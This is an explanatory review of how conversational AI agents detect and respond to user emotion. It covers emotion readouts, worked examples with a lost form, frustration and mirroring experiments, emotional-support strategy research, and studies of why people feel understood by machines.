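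valence = 0.5 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × (−0.80) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.615

arousal = 0.5 × (−0.65) + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.22

The point (−0.615, −0.22) is 0.45 from sadness and 0.60 from frustration. The nearest anchor is disgust, at (−0.82, −0.20), which is 0.21 away, although the recogniser assigned disgust zero probability.

This happens because sadness is low in arousal and frustration is fairly high, so their average has a middling arousal that matches neither. The mistake could matter to the user because, in the training data, replies to sad users are warm and reassuring, while replies to disgusted users are brief and slightly distant. When Dindar and colleagues told Sympatheia that a user was disgusted and had the user ask in a neutral voice what people do on rainy days, it answered that it was "totally valid to feel revolted by rain".

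Averaging does less harm when the emotions are close together. A reading split evenly between happy and excited gives (0.80, 0.625), a reasonable description of someone who is one or the other. An even split between tired and surprised gives (−0.025, 0.025), which is practically neutral. That is also wrong, but fairly safe, because the model learned not to comment on a neutral user's feelings. The formula allows for degrees of emotion, as Dindar and colleagues argue, but it doesn't preserve uncertainty as they claim, because a confident reading of one emotion and a reading split between two very different ones can give the same point.

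Sympatheia might not treat every point as if it were the nearest anchor. Dindar and colleagues tested points between the anchors by adding random noise to the coordinates and having a language model score the replies from 1 to 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the average score from 4.32 to 3.79, and a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered it to 3.30. They take this as evidence that Sympatheia tolerates errors in the readout. But adding the first 0.1 lowered the score more than raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 did, which suggests that Sympatheia learned its twelve anchors better than the space between them.

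### What the coordinates added

The main comparison used scores from 1 to 5. On neutral speech, the other models received the emotion in words, such as "The user is angry", and Sympatheia received it as coordinates. On emotional speech, no model received a readout. The last column gives people's ratings of replies to neutral speech.

| Model | Neutral speech, AI judge | Emotional speech, AI judge | Neutral speech, human ratings |
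|---|---|---|---|
| Sympatheia | 4.37 | 4.74 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.59 | 4.69 | 3.32 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.64 | 4.03 | 2.95 |
| GLM-4-Voice (Sympatheia's base model) | 1.76 | 3.80 | 2.23 |

The emotion readout helps most when the voice carries little emotion, so it is most useful when it comes from a source other than the voice. On neutral speech, Sympatheia beats its base model by 2.61 points, while on audibly emotional speech it beats Qwen3-Omni by only 0.05. Without the coordinates, Sympatheia's score on neutral speech falls to 1.88, while adding them raises its score on emotional speech only from 4.74 to 4.85.

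The judge was a language model, Qwen3-Omni, and related Qwen models had written and voiced Sympatheia's training data. Dindar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour that style, although this should have raised Qwen3-Omni's own scores too. They also collected 840 ratings from twenty people. These raters agreed that Sympatheia was best, but they put its lead over Qwen3-Omni at 0.54 points, compared with the judge's 1.78. They preferred Qwen3-Omni to Kimi-Audio, while the judge ranked Kimi-Audio higher. The human ratings are the safer estimate of the size of the effect.

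Both the judge and the human raters had instructions to reward replies that clearly adapted to the stated emotion. A model that only listed indoor activities for a rainy day would have got the lowest score from the judge, even if that was all the user wanted. So these results show that Sympatheia acknowledges an emotion when it receives one, but not whether it should do so.

Sympatheia also changed its wording more than its base model or Qwen2.5-Omni did when the same query came with a different stated emotion. The overlap in wording between its replies was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for the base model and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which often gave nearly the same reply whatever the emotion. The average pitch of Sympatheia's replies also correlated more strongly with the arousal in the prompt, at 0.40 compared with 0.12 for the base model.

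The score of 4.37 also depends on a perfect readout, because the team supplied the correct coordinates. When they supplied coordinates from real recognisers, the scores were lower but still better than with no readout. A face reader using photographs raised the score from 1.92 to 3.64. In live recordings of ten volunteers who acted emotions while asking neutral questions, the score rose from 1.98 to 3.39. A skin-conductance recogniser that was right 44% of the time raised it from 1.84 to 2.74.

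Training seems to matter as well as the information a model receives. Qwen3-Omni received the face photographs themselves and instructions to treat them as evidence of the user's emotion, but scored only 2.23. Larger general-purpose models may follow such instructions better, and Kimi-Audio's score of 3.64 on neutral speech shows how much off-the-shelf models vary.

### Speech models that hear the tone directly

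Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice can work without an emotion readout. They take in the user's speech as audio and produce a spoken reply, so no recogniser has to reduce the voice to an emotion label or a point on an emotion scale. In principle, such a model can use a sigh or a hesitation that has no label, and it avoids the delay of running several programs in sequence.

Commercial voice products don't always work this way, even when they contain a speech model. Hume's own model could take in audio and write and speak the reply itself. An outside language model was optional in EVI 3 but required in EVI 4-mini. Hume told developers that outside models needed the expressions in braces, whereas its own model handled them natively. So in EVI 4-mini, the model that chose the words received text describing the user's voice, which developers had to read the version table to know.

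Even when a model receives the sound, it may not use much of it. Qwen3-Omni scored 4.69 on emotional speech, but Dindar and colleagues had asked for queries that also showed the emotion in their wording. In one, a frustrated user says that all their files are gone and asks what to do now. A model could respond well to that without using the voice at all, so the score doesn't prove that Qwen3-Omni detects emotion in the voice. The voice systems that Yang and colleagues tested with sincere and sarcastic compliments mostly relied on the words.

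*Hume Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of Hume's announcements, gives more recent figures. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a speaker has stressed a particular word. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 73% of the questions correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen 58%, and OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 33%. Hume's new product, Audio Decision, scored 99%. Hume was comparing competitors with a model it sells, and the benchmark doesn't measure emotion. Still, a model that misses which word the user stressed will have trouble with sarcasm. The Google models did much better at comparing the speed, emphasis and style of two clips, scoring 88% and 89%, so they can clearly detect a good deal about how someone is speaking.

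Audio Decision returns to the separate readout. A developer sends audio with a question, such as whether the customer sounds frustrated, and gets back a probability for each possible answer. Hume suggests giving these probabilities to a language model along with the transcript, so the model can decide whether to wait, clarify or escalate. The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers with 75% confidence should be right about 75% of the time. On Hume's internal test set, when Audio Decision was 75% confident, listeners agreed with it 74% of the time. In one group of answers from Qwen3-Omni, the model was 97% confident, but listeners agreed only 46% of the time. Designers therefore can't simply rely on the confidence a speech model reports.

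Scores from different products may not be interchangeable either. Hume's *Expression Measurement API*, which is still available, scores speech on 413 expressions and 190 vocal qualities such as monotone. In Hume's example, a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes scores 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest. These add up to 1.14, so they are separate scores, not shares of a whole. Using them unchanged in Sympatheia's formula would push the point too far from neutral.

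The strongest practical argument for a separate emotion readout is that people can inspect it. If an agent that uses an emotion label responds badly, a developer can see whether the label was wrong or the label was right but the reply was poor. In a speech-to-speech model, the two failures look the same. A designer who wants the richer input could let the speech model answer from the audio and log a separate readout to check afterwards.

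### When the words and the tone disagree

Suppose the user with the lost form says, "Great, I love typing my address twice," and the voice recogniser reports contempt. The instructions in the virtual-reality study require the agent to treat that label as the main evidence of how the user feels. Hume's sample instructions call for the agent to point out the mismatch between the user's words and tone aloud and to answer sarcasm with a joke. The instructions in Empathic Prompting call for it to mention the mismatch gently and ask about it.

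Treating the emotion label as the main evidence worked in the virtual-reality study, where some students noticed and liked that the agent gave their emotion priority over their literal words. But the recogniser in that study could not mistake one emotion for another. An ordinary recogniser can, so an agent that must never ignore the label will sometimes contradict what the user plainly said.

People use sarcasm to complain as well as to play. Joking back suits a playful user, but it is a poor choice when the agent has just lost the user's form. The words and tone of voice may be the same in both cases, so the agent should use the situation to tell them apart rather than follow an instruction to always answer sarcasm with a joke.

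Empathic Prompting handles uncertainty better by having the agent ask a question. In the paper's example, a user describes a picture of poverty in plain words while their face looks sad. The agent says that it senses some melancholy and asks whether there is something about the picture they would like to explore. The user can say no. This suits the kind of session Stacchio and colleagues designed, which is about the user's feelings. Someone filling in a form may find the same remark intrusive, particularly if they were only concentrating. The agent can instead ask about the task, such as whether they would like to carry on now or get a link for later. It then learns what the user needs even if the readout was wrong.

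### Rules for combining

The first rule is to preserve the uncertainty in the emotion readout. For the user in the worked example, the prompt could say "sad 50%, frustrated 30%, neutral 20%; these are probabilities, not strengths". If the model accepts only coordinates, the designer can compute their spread as well as their mean. In that example, the standard deviation of arousal is 0.45 on a scale two units long, whereas a reading that gave disgust a probability of 100% would have a standard deviation of zero. When the spread is that large, leaving the coordinates out is better than sending a point that may represent the wrong emotion.

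Explicit words should outrank a weak readout, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take a detector, with invented figures, that reports annoyance for 60% of annoyed users and 20% of the others. Each report multiplies the odds of annoyance by three:

odds after the report = odds before × (0.60 / 0.20)

If the user says, "I really don't mind, I wanted to change an answer anyway," the odds beforehand might be 1 to 19. The report raises them to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%, and the agent should take the user at their word. If the user says only "Fine, I'll do it again" after losing the form, the odds might start even, and the same report raises the probability to 75%. A recogniser that works from the voice alone gives the same output in both cases, so the weighing has to be done by a part of the system that also has access to the words and the situation.

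A polite "I'm fine" deserves less trust than a statement of distress, so it should weaken a distressed readout without cancelling it.

When the user's words and a fairly strong readout still conflict, the agent should ask the user, but only if the answer would change what it does next. If both readings lead to the same reply, asking wastes the user's time. For example, a user whose form was lost needs an apology and a quick way to finish it, whether they are sad, frustrated or neither.

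Finally, the agent has to work when the readout is missing, because microphones fail, faces leave the picture and some users will refuse to be read. Leaving out a third of the non-neutral readouts during training, as Sympatheia does, is one way to prepare for that. A designer who relies on prompting can partly prepare by testing every instruction with the readout removed. The system should never treat a missing readout as "neutral", as the recogniser in the virtual-reality study did with every emotion it failed to detect, because that label describes the user's emotion without evidence. An agent with no readout can still respond to a complaint in the text or to an event it knows about, such as the loss of the form.

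## Choosing how the reply should treat the emotion

After weighing the readout against the user's words, the agent has to decide what to do about the emotion. It has eight main options and can use several in one reply.

| Option | What it could mean for the user with the lost form | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the emotion | The agent answers a question about the deadline and adds nothing | The emotion makes no difference to the answer, or the readout is weak |
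| Adjust pace and length | It asks one short question at a time | The user seems tired, hurried or upset, but it is unclear which |
| Acknowledge it | It says that nobody should have to fill in a form twice | The user has shown the emotion plainly, or most people would feel it in that situation |
| Mirror it (display the same emotion) | It answers in a subdued voice | The emotion is pleasant or low in energy |
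| Calm it | It says, truthfully, that the first page is safe | The user is anxious and there is real reassurance to give |
| Fix its cause | It restores the answers | The agent has the means to do so |
| Ask about it | It asks whether to carry on now or send a link for later | The possible readings call for different replies |
| Point to human help | It offers the number of a member of staff | The agent can't solve the problem, the user wants a person, or the user's words suggest danger |

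Fixing the cause usually comes first. A user whose lost form answers have been restored needs little comfort, and sympathy is irritating from an agent that could have restored them and didn't. However, Klein (1999) argued in *Computer Response to User Frustration*, an MIT master's thesis, that repair is almost never enough. The cause may lie outside the computer, in a traffic jam or a quarrel at home. A frustrated person also has two problems, the original one and the frustration itself, which makes it harder to concentrate and remember. Klein added that finding and fixing causes would take nearly constant surveillance and a machine as intelligent as a person. The last objection has weakened because current agents can often restore the form themselves, but the other two still apply to anything an agent can't repair.

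An agent can acknowledge an emotion without naming it. "You shouldn't have had to type that twice" suits a user who is angry, tired or mildly bored, while "You sound angry" suits only the angry user.

The right option depends on what caused the emotion as well as which emotion it is, although Hume's sample instructions and Sympatheia's training data both tie particular emotions to particular kinds of reply. For example, if a user is angry because the agent lost a form, the agent should try to repair the mistake, but a user who is angry at a landlord needs a different kind of reply.

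### An agent that listened, sympathised and apologised

The best-known test of acknowledging an emotion is Klein, Moon and Picard's *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999). The researchers told 70 people, most of them MIT students, that they were trying out a web game and could win $100 for a high score. Each person had five minutes to steer a character through a maze and collect treasure. In about half of the games, the character froze nine times, for a total of 81 seconds, while the clock kept running. Most of the freezes came late in the game, and players often complained of being stuck within reach of valuable treasure. After the game, the players with delays rated their frustration at 4.8 on average, against 3.56 for the others.

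The computer then asked each person to evaluate the game, using one of three questionnaires written in the same chatty style. One ignored emotion and had only fixed-choice questions, with no way to mention the delays. Another let people vent through open questions about problems and feelings, but the computer didn't respond to their answers.

The third questionnaire contained the agent. It asked mostly the same questions as the venting version, including how frustrated the person felt, and then replied. It began with active listening, which means repeating back what someone has expressed so that they can correct it. It told people, for example, "it sounds like you felt really frustrated", then asked whether that was about right and offered choices for correcting it. Next it expressed empathy, saying that it must feel lousy to have a simple game derailed by something outside one's control.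 Finally it expressed sympathy, apologising for the computer's part in the "crummy experience". According to Klein, all this came to four sentences on two screens for most people. The agent had no emotion recogniser, so it relied on people's answers to tell how frustrated they were.

Everyone then played the game again without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to twenty. There was no prize this time, and Klein had deliberately made the game dull.

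| Questionnaire | Average second game, players who had delays in the first |
|---|---|
| Support | 967 seconds (about 16 minutes) |
| Ignored | 698 seconds (just under 12 minutes) |
| Venting | 540 seconds (9 minutes) |

The type of questionnaire affected how long the 70 people played (F(2,64) = 8.00, p < .01). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. The supported players played longer than those whose feelings the computer ignored (t(45) = 2.63, p < .01) and longer than those who vented (t(44) = 3.97, p < .01).

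Venting did slightly worse than ignoring on average, but the difference was not significant. Klein suspected that describing the problem made people relive it without helping them get over it. A company that gives annoyed customers a comment box but no reply may have the same effect.

### What longer play measures

Klein and colleagues interpreted the longer play as a sign of relief. They argued that nobody had a reason to continue with a boring game, so people who kept playing on the machine that had annoyed them must have felt better. They had chosen to measure behaviour because people often misjudge their feelings or avoid admitting to them.

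Several other results in the thesis make that interpretation less certain. The three groups didn't differ significantly in the frustration they reported after the questionnaire or the satisfaction they reported after the second game. Klein had also predicted that calmer players would concentrate better and score more points per minute, but they didn't. Two of the twelve supported players who had experienced delays said they felt more frustrated after the questionnaire than before it, yet both played until the game cut them off.

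Playing time also reflected something other than what the questionnaire measured. People who had suffered delays played the second game for longer than people who hadn't (735 seconds against 545), although they had been more frustrated. Klein attributed this to their pleasant surprise that the game finally worked. That is plausible, but it shows that people can play for longer without having been less frustrated beforehand. The agent also lengthened play among people without delays, who had less frustration to relieve. Klein argued that nearly everyone had found the first game somewhat frustrating.

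The supported players may simply have felt more kindly towards the computer because it had apologised, and people often return a courtesy, even to a machine. Klein thought they had become more forgiving, but people can forgive a computer without feeling any better.

A company that earns money from the time people spend with its product also wants longer play. Five of the twelve players who had delays and received support stopped only because the twenty minutes were up. In the abstract of the longer journal version, Klein, Moon and Picard report that people continued for longer with the system that had frustrated them, and they raise the possibility of misuse. For an agent that helps with forms, more time in conversation would usually be a bad sign. Its designers would learn more from whether users finish, how long they take and how they feel about it the next day.

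### When sympathy raised reported frustration

A later experiment seems to contradict Klein's. In *The impact of frustration-mitigating messages delivered by an interface agent* (Baylor, Warren and colleagues, 2005), students filled in an online survey in return for a cinema ticket, while an animated character called Survey Sam stayed on the screen. An error message then popped up and blocked them from answering. Sam responded by apologising, expressing empathy or staying silent.

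Students who received a message of empathy or an apology reported significantly more frustration than those who received neither, but they blamed the program for it, while students who got no message blamed themselves. Sam also seemed more believable and sincere when he expressed empathy than when he apologised. Only thirty of the fifty-seven students who responded to the invitation completed the survey, and the most frustrated may have left before reporting how they felt. If the groups were equal, each version of Sam had about ten students.

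The most likely reason for the different results is that the two teams measured different things. Klein found evidence of relief only in participants' behaviour, not in their self-reports. Baylor and colleagues relied on what students said, and suggest that the message reinforced the students' frustration by validating it. People may well report more frustration after hearing that it is reasonable, and still be willing to carry on.

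What followed the message may matter too. Klein's players received a working game straight after the apology. *Interface agents to alleviate online frustration* (Baylor and Rosenberg-Kima, 2006) describes an experiment with the same design, in which Sam gave his message at the end of the survey. By then there was nothing left to put right, so the message may mainly have reminded students of the obstacle.

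A third possibility is that sympathy works only up to a certain level of frustration. *The effectiveness of social agents in reducing user frustration* (Jaksic, Branco and colleagues, 2006) tested an agent that reacted to people's facial expressions while they browsed a shopping site. Moderately frustrated people said it helped somewhat, while highly frustrated people said it often made things worse. None of these experiments varied the measure, the timing and the level of frustration separately, so they can't show which matters most.

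The shift in blame may be the more useful result for a designer. Klein's agent also told players that the trouble was out of their control. If the program lost the form, saying so keeps users from thinking they are bad with computers. But if the user pressed "delete", it is false to blame the program, and the user may well make the same mistake again. The agent should check what happened before it apologises.

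### Asking, and using the answer

Klein's agent also asked people how they felt before offering sympathy. *Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, presents the same strategy with an earlier step, finding out whether the user is willing to talk, since someone in a hurry may not be.

Bickmore and Schulman (2007), in *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, tested how an agent should reply after asking users how they feel. They made sixteen people anxious with an arithmetic test rigged to produce low scores, and then a life-sized animated woman named Louise asked how they were feeling. In one version, people chose from six answers, such as "stressed" or "disappointed", and Louise responded with words and a facial expression that suited their choice. In the other, people could say whatever they liked,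 but Louise always replied, "Really? That is interesting to hear."

Each person tried both versions, and the researchers analysed data from fifteen people. Positive feeling fell less from its level before the test with the menu and fitting reply (2.5 points) than with free speech (4.9 points). People were also more satisfied with Louise (3.2 against 2.6 out of 7), although that difference just misses significance on the usual two-sided test. Negative feeling changed by the same amount in both versions.

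Bickmore and Schulman concluded that responding accurately matters more than letting people express themselves freely. A language model can now allow both, so designers rarely have to choose. The comparison was also unfair to free expression, because "That is interesting to hear" is a poor answer to almost any feeling. Their result is still a reason to avoid asking a question and then ignoring the answer, as happened with Klein's venting questionnaire.

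### What a car's voice says about mirroring

The main evidence for mirroring comes from a driving simulator. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) showed forty experienced drivers about five minutes of film and television clips that were either happy or sad and disturbing. The drivers then drove a simulated route for about fifteen minutes with a "virtual passenger", a recorded woman's voice. It made the same 36 remarks to everyone, such as asking how the car was performing, but sounded energetic and happy for half of each group and subdued and sad for the other half. *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (Nass and colleagues, 2005) describes the same design.

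Drivers whose mood matched the emotion in the voice had fewer than half as many accidents as the others (F(1,36) = 4.10). They also talked to the voice more (F(1,36) = 4.50) and felt more alert (F(1,36) = 4.29). They tended to react faster to the sound of a horn, but that difference was not significant. Neither voice was better for everyone. Jonsson and colleagues think people find it easier to attend to a voice whose emotion matches their own.

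This evidence is encouraging but not strong. There were only about ten drivers in each combination of mood and voice, they drove in a PlayStation 2 game, and the result for accidents was right at the conventional 5% significance threshold. The study also involved no errors in detecting emotion, because the researchers had created the moods themselves.

The study supports only a limited kind of mirroring, though people sometimes read more into it. Upset drivers heard a subdued voice that didn't mention their feelings. The voice was never angry or frightened, so the results don't show how people would respond to an agent that matched their anger or fear. A text agent could similarly drop its exclamation marks when a user is sad. Jonsson and colleagues also warn that a voice that follows every change of mood would be tiring and would seem disturbed, so an agent should follow the general mood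 of a conversation and ignore brief changes.

Other evidence on safety is mixed. *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that report better driving when a system matches the driver's state. In the paper's own experiment, sixty BMW employees recalled something that had made them angry or sad, then drove in a simulator. Each tried a plain interface and four others. The top-ranked interface, by a small margin, was an assistant that said that it understood, that it sometimes felt the same way, and that it could play some music. Seventeen people noticed no difference between this assistant and one that only offered the radio. The assistant's claim to feel the same way was untrue, and a designer can leave it out.

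The lowest-ranked of the four interfaces mirrored the driver's emotion crudely, by filling a screen with a matching angry or sad face. People may have disliked being told how they felt as much as they disliked the face. None of the interfaces improved the driving. Before the study, some BMW researchers had worried that reflecting negative emotions might intensify them, but they also expected people to accept such a system more readily.

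Mirroring the user's emotion is safest when the emotion is pleasant, or unpleasant but quiet. With an angry or panicking user, the agent can match the seriousness of the situation while keeping its own voice steady.

### Explore, comfort, act

In a longer conversation, the agent also has to decide what order to do things in. The Emotional Support Conversation dataset of 2021 (ESConv) adapts a sequence from helping-skills theory, from counselling, to text conversations between a person seeking support and a supporter. The supporter first explores the problem, then comforts the person, and then helps them act. The order matters because advice given too early may solve the wrong problem, and comfort without exploration tends to be generic.

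Many later projects turn such steps into instructions for a model. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), for example, defines clarification as one brief, focused question that doesn't combine several questions. An empathetic statement reflects what the experience may feel like, and takes priority over solving the problem. In collaborative planning, the agent and the person look for a small next step that the person is ready to take.

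Suppose a user says, "I can't face this form again." The agent could ask which part is putting them off. If it is the page about a recent divorce, the agent could say that a divorce is hard to discuss with a stranger and suggest filling in the rest of the form today.

These steps can take fewer than three turns. The instructions in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) let a model combine strategies, choosing after each one whether to continue or let the other person speak. This suits practical tasks, where the cause of the emotion may already be clear. An agent that has just lost the form doesn't need to explore why the user is annoyed. It can apologise and offer a repair in the same message.

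### How well language models choose

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, report that language models choose among these strategies with low accuracy and are strongly biased toward certain ones. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, found the same two weaknesses. They attribute part of the problem to ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model one correct reply at each point and nothing about the alternatives. They searched through many possible continuations of a conversation and trained three small models to prefer the better strategy at each turn, which improved accuracy and reduced the bias.

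"Accuracy" in this research usually means choosing the same strategy as the supporter in the dataset, but a model that chooses differently may have chosen better. *HEART* (2026) had people and 16 language models write the next reply to 300 conversation histories based on ESConv. Human raters, who didn't know which was which, preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest ties. The replies from the original dataset came last, behind every model, and won only 11% of their comparisons.

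The human writers in *HEART* still did better at helping someone see a problem differently, naming tension in the conversation and making subtle changes of tone, particularly when the other person was resisting. The raters were judging single replies to somebody else's problem, so they couldn't tell whether the replies would have helped. Language models, which many teams now use as judges, were more likely to favour warm but generic replies when they disagreed with people.

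Professionals found more serious faults when they held the whole conversation themselves. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight counsellors with doctoral training in psychology played difficult clients who, for example, gave minimal answers or rejected help. Each talked to three of eight Chinese systems. They found that many of the systems offered brief empathy and then went straight to advice, skipping most of the exploration, and that some took the client's side too strongly.

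Most worryingly, the counsellors said that the systems often mistook indirect signs of danger for ordinary distress or a casual goodbye. The researchers then tested 17 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on simulated clients. Nearly all did substantially worse with difficult clients than with cooperative ones, though large general-purpose models generally coped better than specialised ones. This larger test didn't measure whether the systems recognise danger, because the researchers didn't instruct the simulated clients to express it.

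An agent shouldn't wait for an explicit request before it mentions human help. If a user abandons a form with "Never mind, it won't matter soon", the agent should ask plainly whether they are safe and tell them how to reach a person immediately. Offering a phone number does little harm if the user only meant that they were changing jobs.

### How much emotion to show

The agent also has to decide how strongly to express emotion. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) gave 51 people twelve situations, such as a promotion, insomnia or a death, each with three prepared replies: one unemotional, one moderately emotional and one deeply emotional.

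Preferences varied with the situation (F(11,539) = 2.75, p = .002). People more often chose the deeply emotional reply for good news, such as a job offer, and the moderate one for regret over past mistakes. After a break-up, relatively many preferred moderate or unemotional replies. These patterns are only suggestive, because no two situations differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. Men and women didn't differ reliably either, so the study doesn't support setting an agent's tone by gender.

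Moderate and deep replies got almost the same overall ratings (7.98 and 7.96), far above unemotional ones (4.96). But ratings of the deep replies varied much more, so Huang and colleagues recommend moderate emotion as the default. After seeing examples, fourteen people changed their preference towards deeper replies and nine changed from deep to moderate, so a preference that a user sets on the first day may not last.

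All twelve situations were important life events, and the participants read about them rather than experiencing them. Someone with a question about a form probably wants a less emotional reply than someone who is grieving, though this study didn't test that.

### One message under three readouts

Suppose the user with the lost form has finished the questions and now has to add a picture of their passport. The upload has failed twice because the file exceeds a 5 MB limit that the page doesn't mention. The application is open until Friday, and the agent can shrink the file and attach it. The user asks, "Is a photo of my passport OK?"

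**Frustrated (80%).** "Yes, a photo is fine. I'm sorry about the two failed uploads. The page has a 5 MB limit but doesn't show it. If you send the photo here, I'll shrink it and attach it."

The answer comes first because the user asked a question and probably has little patience for a preamble. The agent apologizes for the failed uploads, so the apology makes sense even if the readout is wrong. It correctly blames the page, and the repair follows immediately. The agent doesn't mirror the frustration or ask about it because it already knows a likely cause and can remove it.

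**Anxious (80%).** "Yes, a photo is fine. The uploads failed only because the file was over 5 MB, and your other answers are safe. You can send the photo here, and I'll shrink it, attach it and tell you when it's in. You have until Friday."

An anxious user may be wondering whether the failures have damaged the application. The agent calms them by saying that their answers are safe, that there is time, and that it will confirm that the photo has arrived. "Don't worry" would tell them none of this. If the deadline had been an hour away, the agent would have had to say so and attach the photo first, because the user could lose the application by relying on false reassurance.

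When the user's emotion is uncertain (40% frustrated, 35% anxious, 25% neutral), the agent could reply, "Yes, a photo is fine. Sorry about the two failed uploads. The file was over the 5 MB limit. If you send it here, I can shrink and attach it, or I can show you how to do it yourself."

Here the agent responds to what happened without guessing how the user feels. It doesn't ask about the feeling either, because it would offer the same help whatever the answer. Instead, it offers a choice about the task, and the user's response may make the feeling clearer. If they send the photo and add, "Will it still get there in time?", that question is better evidence of anxiety than the readout was.

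## Why people feel understood by a machine

The user with the passport photo may feel understood even though they know that a program wrote "I'm sorry about the two failed uploads". The oldest explanation in HCI is that people respond to computers socially without deciding to.

### Politeness to a computer

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued from 35 studies that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines. One rule they tested was politeness. Voters give kinder answers when a mayor asks how he is doing than when a pollster asks about him, and Reeves and Nass expected people to be kinder in the same way when they evaluate a computer on that same computer.

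Twenty-two people, all daily computer users, worked with a computer that displayed only text and buttons in black and white. It taught each person twenty facts about Americans, gave them a test, and said that it had done a great job. Half then used the same computer to rate its performance on 22 adjectives, and the other half used a different computer across the room. Ratings given on the same computer were higher for 20 of the 22 adjectives. They also varied less from person to person, as polite answers do. Everyone said afterwards that they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer.

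The result held when people answered on a paper questionnaire instead of a second computer, and when the computers spoke. Speech made people no more polite than text did. It seems unlikely that they were being polite to the programmer, since nobody reported thinking of one. Those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so they would have had no reason to be franker on the second.

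Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why people respond socially to machines. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people still treat anything that behaves socially as a person unless they make an effort not to. Reeves and Nass concluded that this reaction is automatic and universal, but later research has undermined that claim more than the rest of their explanation.

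### Later replications

The theory is now called CASA, for "Computers Are Social Actors". Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, using the same scripts. In the 1994 original, which had about ten people in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 when people gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. In Heyselaar's version, ratings averaged 5.7 in both cases (d = −0.03). Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

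Heyselaar suspects that people treat a technology as a social partner only while it is new. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now expect computers to share data. The scores fit this second explanation, since both groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994. But ratings from a Dutch university in 2022 aren't strictly comparable with ratings from Stanford thirty years earlier.

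Other results are mixed. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2020 replication with robots. In *One size fits all?*, people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29, but still finds one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* partly replicated a 2019 experiment. A humanlike conversational style still increased social presence (the sense of dealing with someone), but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

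It is no longer safe to assume that everyone automatically treats every computer as a person, but this is weaker evidence about current agents than it might seem. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. An agent that answers a user's particular worry gives that user much more reason to feel understood than a quiz program that praises itself.

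People may feel understood by an agent without mistaking it for a person. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Ladak, Noh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. Users liked humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance, but they also liked what a friend can't offer, such as constant availability and endless tolerance.

### A month with a relational agent

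In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard examined whether a computer's social behaviour would still work after the first meeting. They defined relational agents as programs designed to build long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. Their agent, Laura, was an animated exercise adviser who talked with people at home for about ten minutes a day. Laura's lines were scripted, and people answered by choosing from menus.

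The study began with 101 people. One group had the relational Laura, another had a plain version, and a third had no agent. All three groups recorded their activity and received progress charts and advice about walking.

The relational Laura made small talk, joked, addressed people as friends and sympathised when they felt unwell. She appeared closer on the screen and occasionally asked how she and the user were getting on. The program also stored what people said, so if someone liked exercising with a friend, Laura could ask about it in a later conversation. She ended each conversation by arranging when to talk again. The plain Laura discussed exercise, progress and obstacles with almost none of these behaviours.

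| Measure | Relational Laura | Plain Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura, day 27 (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 4.33 |
| Agreement on tasks, day 27 (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.11 |
| Agreement on goals, day 27 (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 4.61 |
| Wish to continue with Laura (1 to 4) | 2.52 | 2.04 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | 69% | 35% |
| Days a week with 30 minutes of activity, end of the month | 6.22 | 6.25 |

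Only the differences in bond, liking, wish to continue and choice of goodbye were statistically significant on one-sided tests. People grew fonder of the relational Laura, but they didn't exercise more or agree with her more about what to do. All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards, and the fall was sharpest among people who had used the relational version.

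In her slides *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, Picard reports that people with an agent increased their physical activity compared with people without one. The paper supports this only for the least active participants. In the last week of the month, those who had either version of the agent, Laura, were active for 30 minutes on an average of 5.66 days, against 3.36 for those without an agent. The researchers chose this subgroup after the study had started, and the result is evidence that having an agent helps, not that making it relational does.

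Because the two versions differed in so many ways, the study can't show whether memory, sympathy or small talk caused the effect. One participant didn't know whether Laura cared or had feelings, but added, "it worked for me and I'm happy." The study does show how the effect can wear off. Most of the people interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point, and a few said this reduced their motivation to exercise. Language models can vary their wording far more, though they also have stock phrases.

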